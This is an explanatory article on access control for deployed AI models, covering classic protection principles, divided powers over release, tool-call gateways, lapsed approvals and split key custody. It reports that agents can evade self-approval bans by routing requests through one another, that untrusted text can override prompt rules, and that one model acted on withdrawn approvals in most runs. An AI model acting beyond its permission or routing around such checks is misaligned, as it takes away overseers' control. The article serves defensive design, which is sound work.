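# Access control for deployed AI models and their outputs

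## What is gated, and the principles of protection

Access control for AI models consists of the rules, software and human decisions that determine who may use a model, for what purpose and in which version. Developers rarely offer a capable model to everyone on the same terms. A developer may sell one version to the public, reserve a stronger one for vetted customers, and refuse certain requests from both groups. The *gate* is the whole system that enforces these choices.

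Most of the ideas behind such gates are older than the models. Between 1971 and 1987, computer scientists worked out how a shared machine can limit each user to their own permissions, and people who design controls for AI have adopted much of that vocabulary. Some of it fits AI badly, mainly because part of the gate is often a trained model that nobody can read line by line, but some of it fits well.

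### Weights, service and outputs

A gate can control the weights, the running service, or each output. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the file that holds them can run the model without the gate and change it at will. The running service is the model as customers reach it over a network, on machines that the developer controls, so controlling the service means controlling accounts and versions. To control outputs, the gate examines each request or answer and stops some of them while the service continues for everyone else.

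Some model outputs are text for a person to read. When a model works as an agent, it also writes commands that software carries out, such as opening a file or changing a database. Engineers call these tool calls. Dangerous text does no harm until somebody uses it, but a tool call can do harm as soon as it runs, so any check has to happen before then. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes such a check for agents that write software. The system intercepts every system call, which is a program's request to the core of the operating system for something like a file or a connection, and evaluates it before the core executes it. A profile written in advance settles some calls, and a language model judges whether the rest are safe and needed for the task. Because the system blocks individual calls, the harmless remainder of a tool's work can continue.

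For some years, developers mostly debated whether to publish or withhold a model's weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that this choice was too narrow. A model is information, which people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let others use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. The paper's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of uses such as mass disinformation.

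His counter-example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to give offensive replies. The researchers published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. No partial disclosure allowed only the good uses. A developer also cannot take information back once it is released, or stop recipients from passing it on.

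Shevlane therefore wanted two kinds of control together. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from removing the use controls, and they work best when the user has no local copy to modify. Shevlane also considered the objection that this concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Where a model runs does not determine who decides on access, and he answered that other bodies could make those decisions or governments could regulate them.

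### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Knowing about a flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker break in. The developer offers the public a restricted version, in which a filter blocks requests that look like preparation for an attack. Vetted security firms get the full version, which runs on the same weights. They also get a tool, a test machine on which the model can run code to confirm that a flaw is real.

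In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted in some areas. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate models that detect forbidden content) screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. A weaker model answers the requests they flag. The programme for vetted users began in April with about 50 partners and was adding about 150 organisations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its cyber-capable models.

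In an arrangement like this, the gate is the only difference between the two products, so if the filter fails, the public can use the full version.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the question of who may do what a general form. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, called anything that needs protection an *object*. He called a context that carries certain powers a *domain*; a user's account is one, and so is a running program. The access matrix has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and each cell lists the kinds of access that the domain has to the object. Part of the matrix for the flaw-finding model might look like this:

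| Domain | Weights | Restricted version | Full version | Test machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | – | query | – | – |
| Vetted security firm | – | query | query | run code |
| Serving software | read | – | – | – |
| Access office | – | owner | owner | owner |
| Custodians of the weights | owner | – | – | – |

The access office is the developer's team for vetting customers. The weights column is almost empty because no customer needs to read the weights file to use the model.

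Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix, and for a gate these matter as much as the entries. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add any entry in that object's column. So the access office can write "query" into the row of a newly vetted firm, but it cannot give that firm the weights, because it lacks owner access to them. A domain can also pass on an access it holds if the entry has a mark called the copy flag. If the firm's "query" had the flag, the firm could admit an unvetted subcontractor.

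Lampson called it an unresolved issue whether an owner should be able to take access away. Most systems of the time allowed it, and he sketched a rule under which an owner could remove any entry except one marked "protected". He also noted that under his rules a domain cannot stop a subordinate domain from cooperating with an independent third one, for example to cheat on a test. He suggested that whoever grants an access should first need a further right, "augment", over the domain that receives it. This rule covers only grants made inside the system. It would not stop a vetted firm from emailing the model's answers to an outsider, because the firm needs only the access it was meant to have to do so.

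In his scheme, the system itself attaches the sender's identity to every message, a smaller point that applies especially well to AI. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot affect the first number. If a request to the flaw-finding model opens with the claim that its writer works for a vetted firm, that claim is worthless as identification because the sender controls that part of the message. Only the account name that the serving software adds should count as identification.

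Since most cells are empty, real systems store the matrix in pieces. An access control list keeps a column with its object, as a list of who may use that object. A capability keeps an entry with its holder, as a token that nobody can forge. The developer can remove a firm from a list at once, but has to cancel a capability or wait for it to expire.

### The reference monitor

An access matrix protects a system only if some mechanism checks requests against it. The US Air Force needed such a mechanism in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Its consultant Anderson reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that the operating systems of the day could not withstand a hostile user. They had 100,000 instructions or more, nearly all of that code had unrestricted access to memory,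 and one mistake anywhere could give an intruder control of the machine.

His panel's remedy was the *reference monitor*, a component that compares every access a running program attempts with the accesses its user is allowed. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

- it must be tamper-proof;
- the system must always invoke it;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, exhaustively if necessary.

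The demand for tamper-proofing rules out the easy design of writing the flaw-finding model's rules into the prompt, the instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that treats AI agents as operating systems, explains that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control, so that text can override the rule, however carefully it is worded. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because the check must also cover every path, and a monitor that is itself a model still reads text that the agent controls.

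Anderson applied constant invocation to the operating system as well as to ordinary programs. For a model developer, the equivalent is a check that covers its own engineers, its test servers and any cloud company that resells the service.

Of the definition's requirements, the size limit is the hardest for gates on AI to meet. A classifier is a large trained model, and nobody can establish by inspection that it is correct. The code around it can be small, since it only looks up the account, gets the classifier's score, compares the score with a threshold, and releases or withholds the answer. That code can meet Anderson's standard, but it relies on a classifier that cannot, which limits what anyone can prove about the gate as a whole.

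### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Three years later, in 1975, the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". They offered eight design principles that tend to make the flaws fewer and less serious. Five of them apply directly to the example.

*Least privilege* means that each program and user has only the rights needed for the job. The classifier needs to read requests but not the model's weights. If its server cannot reach the weights, an intruder who takes over that server cannot use it to steal them.

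*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the gate checks a firm's standing only at login, a firm that the developer expels at noon may still be querying the full version at five. In the later practice of zero trust, according to *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), authorisation is likewise a decision for each request, based on identity, resource and current context. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the principle to every step of an agent's reasoning loop.

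Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system denies access unless there is a reason to permit it. If the classifier crashes, the flaw-finding model should return no output. This default makes mistakes easier to notice. When a system that grants permission makes an error, it wrongly refuses a user, who complains, whereas an error in a system that lists exclusions lets somebody in, and perhaps nobody notices. In the example, the list of vetted firms follows the principle because it is a list of permissions. The public filter instead searches for forbidden requests and lets the rest through, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

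*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys to open a lock, as a bank safe-deposit box does. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. For example, if both the access office and a separate security team must approve each new firm, an impostor who fools one employee still does not get access to the full version.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Errors that open an unwanted access path go unnoticed in normal use, which does not involve trying improper paths. People have to find these errors by inspecting the design, which they can do only if it is small. The developer is better off with one short piece of checking code for both versions than with a separate check inside every product.

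The remaining principles are open design, under which protection must not depend on keeping the mechanism secret; least common mechanism, under which users share as little machinery as possible; and psychological acceptability, under which controls should be easy for people to use correctly. The principles can conflict. A single checking program for everybody is economical, but it goes against least common mechanism because all users share it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principles were most useful as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a sign of a possible problem and a reason to review that part of the design.

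They had more reservations about two other ideas from physical security. The *work factor* is the effort needed to get around a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. It is hard to calculate when the attacker is really looking for a mistake. *Compromise recording* means keeping a reliable trace of a breach that the system failed to prevent, but they objected that a clever intruder can undo the record. Designers of controls for agents are more hopeful about it. The *Five-Plane* architecture treats the audit record as a primary part of the system, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this objection in part by keeping the record where the agent cannot write.

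### Separation of duties

Businesses worry more about fraud and error than about disclosure, which was the Air Force's concern. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, published in 1987 by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that defences against fraud and error deserved equal standing with those against disclosure. In a company purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records that the goods have arrived, and another approves the payment, so that no one can steal without an accomplice. Clark and Wilson made this *separation of duties* a requirement on computer systems, with the basic rule that a person who may create or certify a procedure may not also carry it out.

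Separation of duties suits the life of a model better than the two-key rule, because it covers a whole process rather than a single moment. In the example, the engineer who puts a new version into service should not be the person who certified its safety tests. A more flexible form applies the rule to each case separately, so a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never do both for the same voucher. Similarly, a member of the access office could propose one firm and approve another.

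Software can similarly divide its work between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow an action, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. The decision point can then be complicated and change often while the enforcement point stays small. The division also creates two weaknesses, since somebody may forge a decision or find a route that avoids the enforcement point.

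Several designs from 2026 address both. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, an agent's proposal becomes a precise contract, one component certifies the contract under a named version of the policy, and a separate broker acts only after verifying the certificate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* prevents actions from bypassing the broker by having the infrastructure reject all other credentials. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* divides the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and ties each single-use approval to the exact bytes that will run. If the flaw-finding model gets permission for a harmless scan of the test machine, it cannot swap in a different command afterwards.

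### Five powers and five views

Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to determine whether a user named O'Hara can read a file. The answer depends on the file's permissions, on whether O'Hara can change those permissions, and on whether O'Hara can change who may change them. Asking the same questions about a gate on an AI model identifies five powers.

*Policy* is the power to write the rules and thresholds that the gate applies, such as how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. *Admission* is the power to let a particular model version enter service. *Authorisation* is the power to allow a particular request, output or action by a model in service. *Key custody* is control of the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights or sign approvals. *Rollback* is the power to withdraw a model version and restore an earlier approved one.

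*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a design for controlling high-impact models, names these five as privileges that a production system should keep separate. Some see that separation as the main thing a gate needs. Others would focus on the weights, splitting custody of them and of their keys so that no single party can release a usable copy. Supporters of vetting would decide mainly by who is asking, while those who trust classifiers more would judge each request and answer, regardless of the user. Still others would build the control into the model itself, so that it cannot find flaws unless the right user unlocks that ability.

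Developers can combine these, and the flaw-finding example mixes two. The disagreement is over which to rely on when another fails. Much of it depends on whether every request passes through the gate and who can withdraw a model once it is in use. It also matters whether different people hold the nominally separate roles, and how much of any such design anyone can prove.

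## The case for dividing the powers over a model

Suppose the flaw-finding model is due for release on Friday, and on Wednesday its cybersecurity test comes back slightly over the limit. If the engineer in charge can also edit the limit, the test provides no protection. A deadline and a plausible reason to think the limit was too strict would be enough to lead even an honest engineer to raise it. An intruder who had taken over the engineer's account could raise it too.

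Classifiers miss things, and people get tired, rushed and fooled. A developer should therefore expect any one of them to fail at some point, and divide the powers over a model so that one failure is not enough to release a dangerous model or a dangerous answer. This arrangement does not require better engineers or classifiers. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* reproduces Saltzer and Schroeder's wording of the two-key rule, which lets different programs, organisations or individuals hold the keys, so the rule covers software components as well as staff.

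SAGE, Eslamimehr's design, applies the argument to a model's whole life, from testing to withdrawal. Much of the design depends on one document that several of the five powers handle.

### The release manifest

The document is a signed record for one candidate version. Its fields are below, with invented entries for the flaw-finding model.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | A hash, or short fingerprint, of the model, its prompt, its tools and its routing | Changes if the team adds a tool |
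| q_d, β_d | For each risk domain d, the measured risk and the highest risk allowed | Cybersecurity: 0.02 measured, 0.03 allowed |
| A | Whether access controls are ready | Yes: the list of vetted firms works |
| M | Whether monitoring is ready | Yes: staff will see a jump in flagged requests |
| R | Whether rollback is ready | Yes: the team has rehearsed it |
| S | Whether the version has passed its security review | Yes |
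| X | Whether independent approvers have agreed | Yes |
| O | Unresolved findings that block release | None |
| t_exp | The moment the manifest expires | Midnight on 1 October |
| σ | The signature | Valid |

There are six risk domains: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment. A program assembles the manifest in one fixed format, so that the same contents always give the same fingerprint. Two independent approvers, one for security and one for safety, then sign it. An admission service checks the signatures, confirms that the model about to go live is the one in the manifest, and works out whether the version is eligible:

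Rel = (σ is valid) ∧ (t < t_exp) ∧ (O is empty) ∧ A ∧ M ∧ R ∧ S ∧ X ∧ (q_d ≤ β_d for every domain d)

Here t is the current time and ∧ means "and". Rel is 1 if every term is true and 0 otherwise, and a version with Rel = 0 stays offline.

Eslamimehr proves that worsening a condition can never make an ineligible version eligible. An ineligible version already has at least one false term. Lowering a risk limit, withdrawing an approval, adding a blocking finding, letting the manifest expire or damaging its signature either leaves that condition's own term unchanged or makes it false. None of these changes can make a different false term true, so at least one term remains false and Rel stays at 0.

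The proof is short, but it would not hold for some approval processes. For example, if a process automatically extended expired certificates by 30 days, a team with a weak case could do better by missing the deadline than by applying on time.

Similarly, in *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), adding a policy can only narrow what an agent may do. When two policies apply, the agent may do only what both allow, anything either forbids stays forbidden, and the stricter numerical limit applies.

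Both results cover changes in only one direction. Raising β_d can make a rejected model eligible, and in Rajagopalan and Rao's system a missing policy adds no restriction, so deleting one can widen what the agent may do. Neither result prevents an approver who also controls the limits from loosening them, which is why policy and admission are divided. The predicate also does not check whether each "yes" is accurate. If somebody marks monitoring as ready when it is not, the term is still true and the model goes live.

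### Two manifests that fail

Suppose the risk limit is 0.03 in every domain. Version 7 of the flaw-finding model has a measured risk of 0.04 for cyberattack and 0.005 in each of the other five domains. It meets the other conditions, including monitoring and rollback, and both approvers have signed. The average risk over the six domains is about 0.011, so a rule based on the average would pass the model. Under SAGE's rule, the cyberattack term is false, so Rel = 0 regardless of the results in the other domains.

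The team could take away the test machine, which might lower the cyberattack score. But the fingerprint covers the model's tools, so removing the machine creates a new candidate that needs a new evaluation and new signatures. The team could instead ask whoever holds the policy power to raise the limit to 0.04. That might be reasonable, but somebody outside the release team has to agree to it.

Version 6 passed every check and has been in service since the summer. Its manifest expires at midnight on 1 October. Until then, t < t_exp holds and the version is eligible. At midnight that condition becomes false, and version 6 has to leave service even though the model hasn't changed, because SAGE requires every live version to be eligible. Nobody can extend the date by editing the manifest, because the edited manifest would no longer match its signature.

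Expiry makes sense because test results become outdated as attackers develop new methods. However, a developer could lose a working product if its approvers are all away. SAGE treats this risk as preferable to letting a model run indefinitely on old evidence.

### A request in the running service

A live version still has to decide how to handle each request. For example, a member of the public might ask the restricted version for working code to attack a particular router.

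The service first identifies the account and applies the limits for its tier, such as how many requests it may make and which tools it may use. Fixed rules catch requests that match an exact prohibition. Separately trained classifiers then score the request and the conversation around it, and the system keeps the highest score for each risk domain so that one classifier's low score cannot cancel another's high one. Next, a policy engine removes any tools and background material that the request should not have, and the model writes an answer. An independent checker reviews the answer before the user sees it. If the answer fails, the user gets a refusal with an explanation useful for defence and safe alternatives.

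The policy engine has five responses to choose from: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that points somewhere useful, an internal review, and the start of an incident process that people have already authorised. For each one it estimates the risk of catastrophic harm as

K = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm

where ε is an allowance for live traffic being different from the data used to calibrate the system. Take ε = 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.03, with the other numbers invented too. If a full answer has an expected harm of 0.01 and a worst case of 0.9, K is 0.0095 + 0.045, or about 0.055, which is over the ceiling. A limited answer that explains the flaw without attack code might have an expected harm of 0.005 and a worst case of 0.3, giving about 0.02, which is under it.

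The engine takes needless refusals, privacy, reviewers' time and delay into account only when choosing among responses under the ceiling. A full answer above the ceiling stays excluded, however useful it would have been. If no response is under the ceiling, the engine picks the lawful response with the lowest K. Raising ε to reflect more uncertainty can remove responses from the permitted list but cannot add any.

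Unlike the other four responses, the incident process can involve telling someone outside the company about a user. It needs a valid authorisation token and a separate test of whether the law requires disclosure, and disclosure also needs a recorded human approval. No classifier can create the token. Eslamimehr divides the system's possible states into those with a valid token and those without. The service starts without one, and no single action by a classifier or the policy engine can move it to a state with one, so no sequence of those actions can either.

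A classifier can cause a refusal but cannot report anyone, even if it flags a user as a terrorist with the highest possible confidence score. A request gives it evidence only about a text, and people write alarming things for many reasons, including research and fiction. Incident-response software is restricted in the same way. It may disable tools or restore an approved version, but it may not approve itself or change a threshold.

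Dividing the powers this way keeps a faulty or hijacked classifier from giving anyone new powers. But the model still answers dangerous requests that every classifier scores low. How often that happens depends on whether the classifiers tend to miss the same requests, a question that belongs under the case for judging each request and answer.

Eslamimehr specified the signing, access, review and rollback services but did not deploy them. The accompanying experiment sent 84 test cases to each of ten commercial models and scored the replies, so it did not test whether the divided gate works. The case for the division rests on the reasoning above and on computer checks of two small abstract models, discussed later with formal verification.

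### What goes wrong when powers merge

Combining the five powers two at a time shows the value of keeping them apart. In each row below, one person or program controls two of the powers over the flaw-finding model.

| Powers combined | What the holder can do alone |
|---|---|
| Policy and admission | Raise the cyberattack limit from 0.03 to 0.05 for a model under review, then approve it |
| Policy and authorisation | Loosen a rule, let one customer's forbidden request through, then restore the rule |
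| Policy and rollback | Redefine a breach so that a failing version stays in service |
| Admission and key custody | Approve an untested version and sign for the second approver too |
| Admission and rollback | Put an old version with known faults back into service and call it a rollback |
| Authorisation and key custody | Forge a customer's request, approve it, and leave a record that blames the customer |

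Most of these would look normal afterwards. In the first row, the manifest is complete, the signatures are valid and the measured risk is below the limit, so an auditor would have to ask when the limit changed and who changed it.

Software can enforce a rule against approving one's own work, and at least one system that does so has been tested. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, built an agent that checks proposed trades against an investment fund's limits. A trade that breaks a limit waits for an override from someone who is authorized to grant one and did not submit the trade. In their test, the system rejected an override from the trade's submitter, who was authorized to grant overrides, and accepted one from a compliance officer.

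Separate job titles are not enough, though, because whoever holds one power may supply the facts used to exercise another. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), AI agents propose actions, a fixed rule engine decides on them, and a third layer issues the token that allows the act. An attacker who takes over the third layer still cannot widen what the engine has allowed. But that layer also sends the engine reports on how the agents behave, and false reports could lead the engine to allow more. For a model release, the equivalent would be a team that cannot approve its own model but runs the tests that produce the risk scores.

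The design also assumes that the holders of the separate powers do not collude. To collude, people must at least talk to each other and be willing to take a risk, but AI agents can do it through ordinary routing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* repeats an industry warning that agents can get around the ban on approving their own requests by passing them through one another. Separately named agents are therefore not independent approvers if one can instruct the other.

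### Tool calls, with the rules on another machine

SAGE's services have only been proposed, but working code exists for one part of the problem, the authorisation of tool calls. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that authorises these calls on a different machine from the agent. The policy, the users' keys and the passwords for other services all stay on the gateway's side, so an intruder who fully controls the agent cannot rewrite the rules or steal the stored passwords.

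The gateway must identify the sender of each message. Each user has a secret key and signs every message with it. The signature covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a number that works only once, so an eavesdropper cannot send the same message again. When the agent later wants to use a tool, its call must carry the identifier of the latest message that the gateway verified. If the agent reads a web page that says the owner has approved a deletion, that text has no effect, because the gateway relies on the signature. Lampson's system, which itself attached the sender's identity to every message, used the same idea.

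Once the gateway has identified the user, it checks whether the user's role may use the tool, then whether the file, web address or recipient is allowed, then whether the tool has been called too many times. If the call needs a password, the agent refers to it by name, and the gateway fills in the password after approving the call.

Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models, running each attack five times and counting a model as having refused only if it never attempted the dangerous call. The models that went through all eight attacks refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model reached a tool. Kodathala points out that the policy barred those users from those tools, so the test mostly confirmed that the gateway enforced the ban. It does show that, with the gateway, the result no longer depends on which model a company buys. A classifier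 for harmful content flagged only four of the eight attacks, since the rest read like ordinary requests from someone entitled to make them.

A better test of the design removed one part of it. On nine incidents from an earlier study of agents, the full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked what the agent was doing but not for whom blocked four. The other five attacks used tools that the owner needs, so without knowing the user a policy has to allow them for everybody or nobody. (Kodathala wrote the cut-down version for the comparison, so this is not a contest with a rival product.)

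On a set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven attempts to act for the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 100% to 80%. The models had mostly resisted these attacks anyway, and none succeeded even with no defence.

The gateway also combines two of the powers, because it checks each signature with the same secret key that the user signs with and so could forge one. An outsider who does not trust the operator therefore cannot tell from the records whether a customer really made a request. The records could show this if users signed with private keys that the gateway never held, but each message would take longer and the keys would need more management. An agent can also bypass the gateway if its built-in tools stay switched on, which would violate complete mediation.

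In one test of dividing roles against simpler measures, the largest gain came from moving the decision out of the model, and a sandbox, which limits what the operating system lets the program touch, did more than the extra roles. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports on 117 disguised attempts to get a forbidden command past the controls. With no gate, 98.3% got through. A single fixed set of rules outside the model cut that to 43.6%, the full arrangement of planner, gate, executor and auditor cut it to 30.8%, and adding the sandbox cut it to 7.7%.

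In the same tests, instructions alone gave little protection. Three models that had only a prompt telling them to get approval before doing anything dangerous let 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations go ahead.

### When permission lapses between check and use

Suppose an agent gets approval to deploy a new version of some software, but the owner withdraws the approval while the agent is preparing the files. A check that the files and destination are unchanged still succeeds, so the agent installs software that it no longer has permission to install. This is the problem Saltzer and Schroeder raised about remembered checks, on a much shorter timescale.

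In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security notices about now-fixed flaws of this general kind in three agent products. In five of them, an approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it. In one, a user approved a command that runs a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the approved command ran the new contents. In the other twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did more than the approval covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden.

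Telling an agent that its approval has lapsed helps prevent it from acting without permission. In 36 runs, the owner of a resource withdrew approval or changed something that the approval depended on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without permission in 25 of them when it got no signal, and in one when it got a notice. But a notice doesn't help if the approval lapses after the agent last checks.

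Checking again just before acting has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the owner can still withdraw approval between the second check and the act. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, systems that rechecked caught approvals that had lapsed before the recheck but missed those withdrawn just after it. Combining the check and the act into a single step that nothing can interrupt removes this gap. A database can do this by locking a record, confirming the permission and writing the change before it releases the lock.

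The check must also confirm that a single approval meets all the conditions, as Santos-Grueiro's system requires. For example, a manager might approve a change to version 7 of a document, approve it again for version 8, and then withdraw the second approval. A program that checks each condition separately would find an approval in force (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), even though nobody currently allows a change to version 8.

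*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this division into a sequence of steps. A decision to allow an action produces a record, which by itself permits nothing. A second step uses the record to issue a grant for that exact action, and a third uses up the grant while carrying out the action. A grant ends permanently when somebody uses it, when it expires or when its issuer revokes it. If a use and a revocation arrive together, the system puts them in order and the first one takes effect. In a small test program, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one success in each of 100 trials. The test covered a single kind of financial transfer and kept everything in one computer's memory, so it is weak evidence of how the design would work in a large service.

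Enforcing approvals is harder when the approvals and the thing being changed are on different services, as tends to happen when powers are divided, because one service cannot lock another's records. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws approval in the meantime, the reservation still works until it expires. Shorter reservations narrow that gap, but more of them expire unused. In one desktop test with sixteen workers on unrelated tasks, nearly 99% of changes finished when reservations lasted a second, but almost none did when they lasted a tenth of a second. Most of the delay came from how the test's client program was built. With that fixed and the services on cloud machines, over 95% of changes finished within a tenth of a second.

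### What separation costs

Every division adds a connection that can be slow, break or go out of date. Yu and colleagues counted 27 exchanges between components when their agent answered one question about the carbon emissions of a four-holding investment portfolio. They acknowledge that putting components on separate machines adds interfaces, delay, and failures that a single program would not have.

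The new failures can be hard to spot. In the tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the full system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, none of them because of the policy gate. The gate and the sandbox had different lists of folders in which the agent could write, so the sandbox blocked tasks that the gate had approved. When eight processes wrote to the audit record at once, it lost 31% of the entries without any warning. A fix stopped the losses but made each write about four and a half times slower. Nobody found these faults by reading the design, which supports the complaint that a divided system is harder to understand and goes against the principle of economy of mechanism.

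The count of 27 exchanges overstates the burden of access control. Fourteen of them fetched definitions or calculated figures, and others prompted the model for its next step. A system without access control would also need much of that work. The permission checks themselves take little time where researchers have measured them. Kodathala's gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, and Santos-Grueiro's added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took around 50 milliseconds.

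Yu and colleagues also reply that not every component needs its own machine. They would physically separate components that need different credentials or levels of trust, or that grow or change at different rates. Other components can share a machine, as long as it stays clear which one owns each decision. But they add that a division in the design becomes a security boundary only when the credentials and privileges are separate too. By that test, the five powers need real separation, because each exists to stop someone who holds one of the others.

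Developers also use most of these powers rarely. Changing a limit, admitting a version or unlocking the weights might happen a few times a month, so an extra hour for a second approver is acceptable. Authorisation happens on every request, but software does the additional check in well under a second. Rollback is rare too, but it may be urgent, and requiring two people to agree before anyone can withdraw a dangerous model could itself cause harm.

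## The case for splitting custody of keys and weights

Release manifests, classifiers and lists of vetted firms control only the copies of a model that run on the developer's machines. A thief who copies the flaw-finding model's weights avoids all these controls, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that further training could probably easily remove a model's safeguards.

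A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, though it can repair a leaky filter or withdraw a bad version. Some people therefore want to protect the weights first, by splitting custody of the weights and their keys.

The developer can't simply lock the weights in a vault, because the service has to read them all day. It can encrypt them, though, and control who gets the key. (A password trained into the model's own behaviour is a different idea, which comes under building access control into the model.)

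### How a machine gets the key

The usual method is *envelope encryption*. The developer encrypts the weights with a random *data key*, then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key. This *wrapping key* stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use the key but has no command for revealing it. The developer deletes the plain data key and stores the wrapped one beside the encrypted weights. A thief who copies both can't read the weights without the module.

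These modules are slow and the weights can run to terabytes, which justifies using two keys even though one would be simpler. With two keys, the module handles only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The developer can also replace the wrapping key without encrypting the weights again. Using two keys doesn't protect the weights from someone who already has the unencrypted data key.

The next problem is deciding which machines may have the data key. If a password were enough, an intruder who stole the password could collect the key on any computer. Attestation ties the key to a machine that is running approved software. A typical design works like this:

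1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and records the hashes where later software cannot change them.
2. The machine asks a key service for the data key, and the service replies with a random number that it has never used before.
3. The machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, in protected memory. Its processor signs a report that contains the hashes, the random number and the public key, using a signing key that depends on a secret built into the chip.
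4. The key service checks the signature, uses the random number to rule out an old report, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the hardware module unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the machine's public key.
6. The machine uses its private key to recover the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

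If an engineer changes the serving software so that it writes the weights to a disk, the hash changes and the machine gets no key. But an engineer who can also edit the list of approved software can add the new hash, and the key service will then release the key. Changes to the list therefore need their own second approver. A developer that used SAGE's release manifest could also prevent any machine from decrypting a model version without a valid manifest.

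### Splitting a key between three people

Whoever controls the wrapping key can still release everything, so the developer may want to divide that key too. *Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, avoids two problems with cutting the key in half. If the key were cut in half, each holder would know half of it, and losing either half would make the weights unreadable.

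For a scheme in which any two of three people can recover the secret, the developer hides it in a straight line. Two points determine a line, but one point does not. Let the secret be 5, and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The developer picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, in this case 3, which gives the line

y = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

The secret is the value of y when x = 0. The head of security gets the value at x = 1 (8), the head of safety gets the value at x = 2 (11), and an outside trustee gets the value at x = 3 (14).

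If the heads of security and safety combine their shares, they find that y rises by 3 in one step, so the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. The head of security and the trustee find a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step and gives the same secret. The head of safety and the trustee get 11 − (2 × 3) = 5.

The head of security alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 9, the slope would be 16, because 9 + 16 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share gives no information about the secret. The same is true of the other two shares. Using remainders is essential because in ordinary arithmetic, with slopes of zero or more, a share of 8 would reveal that the secret was at most 8.

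A real key is far too large to guess, so the scheme uses a similarly large prime number in place of 17. To require three people out of five, the developer uses a curve with a squared term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve.

The secret exists in full when the developer creates the shares and again when the holders combine them. Both steps should happen inside the hardware module, because otherwise the person running the computer could copy the secret.

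### Two-person rules in practice

Many two-person rules use approval software instead of secret sharing. The software holds a request until a second employee approves it. This is easier to run, but an administrator who controls the software may be able to skip the second approval. With secret sharing, no administrator can calculate a missing share.

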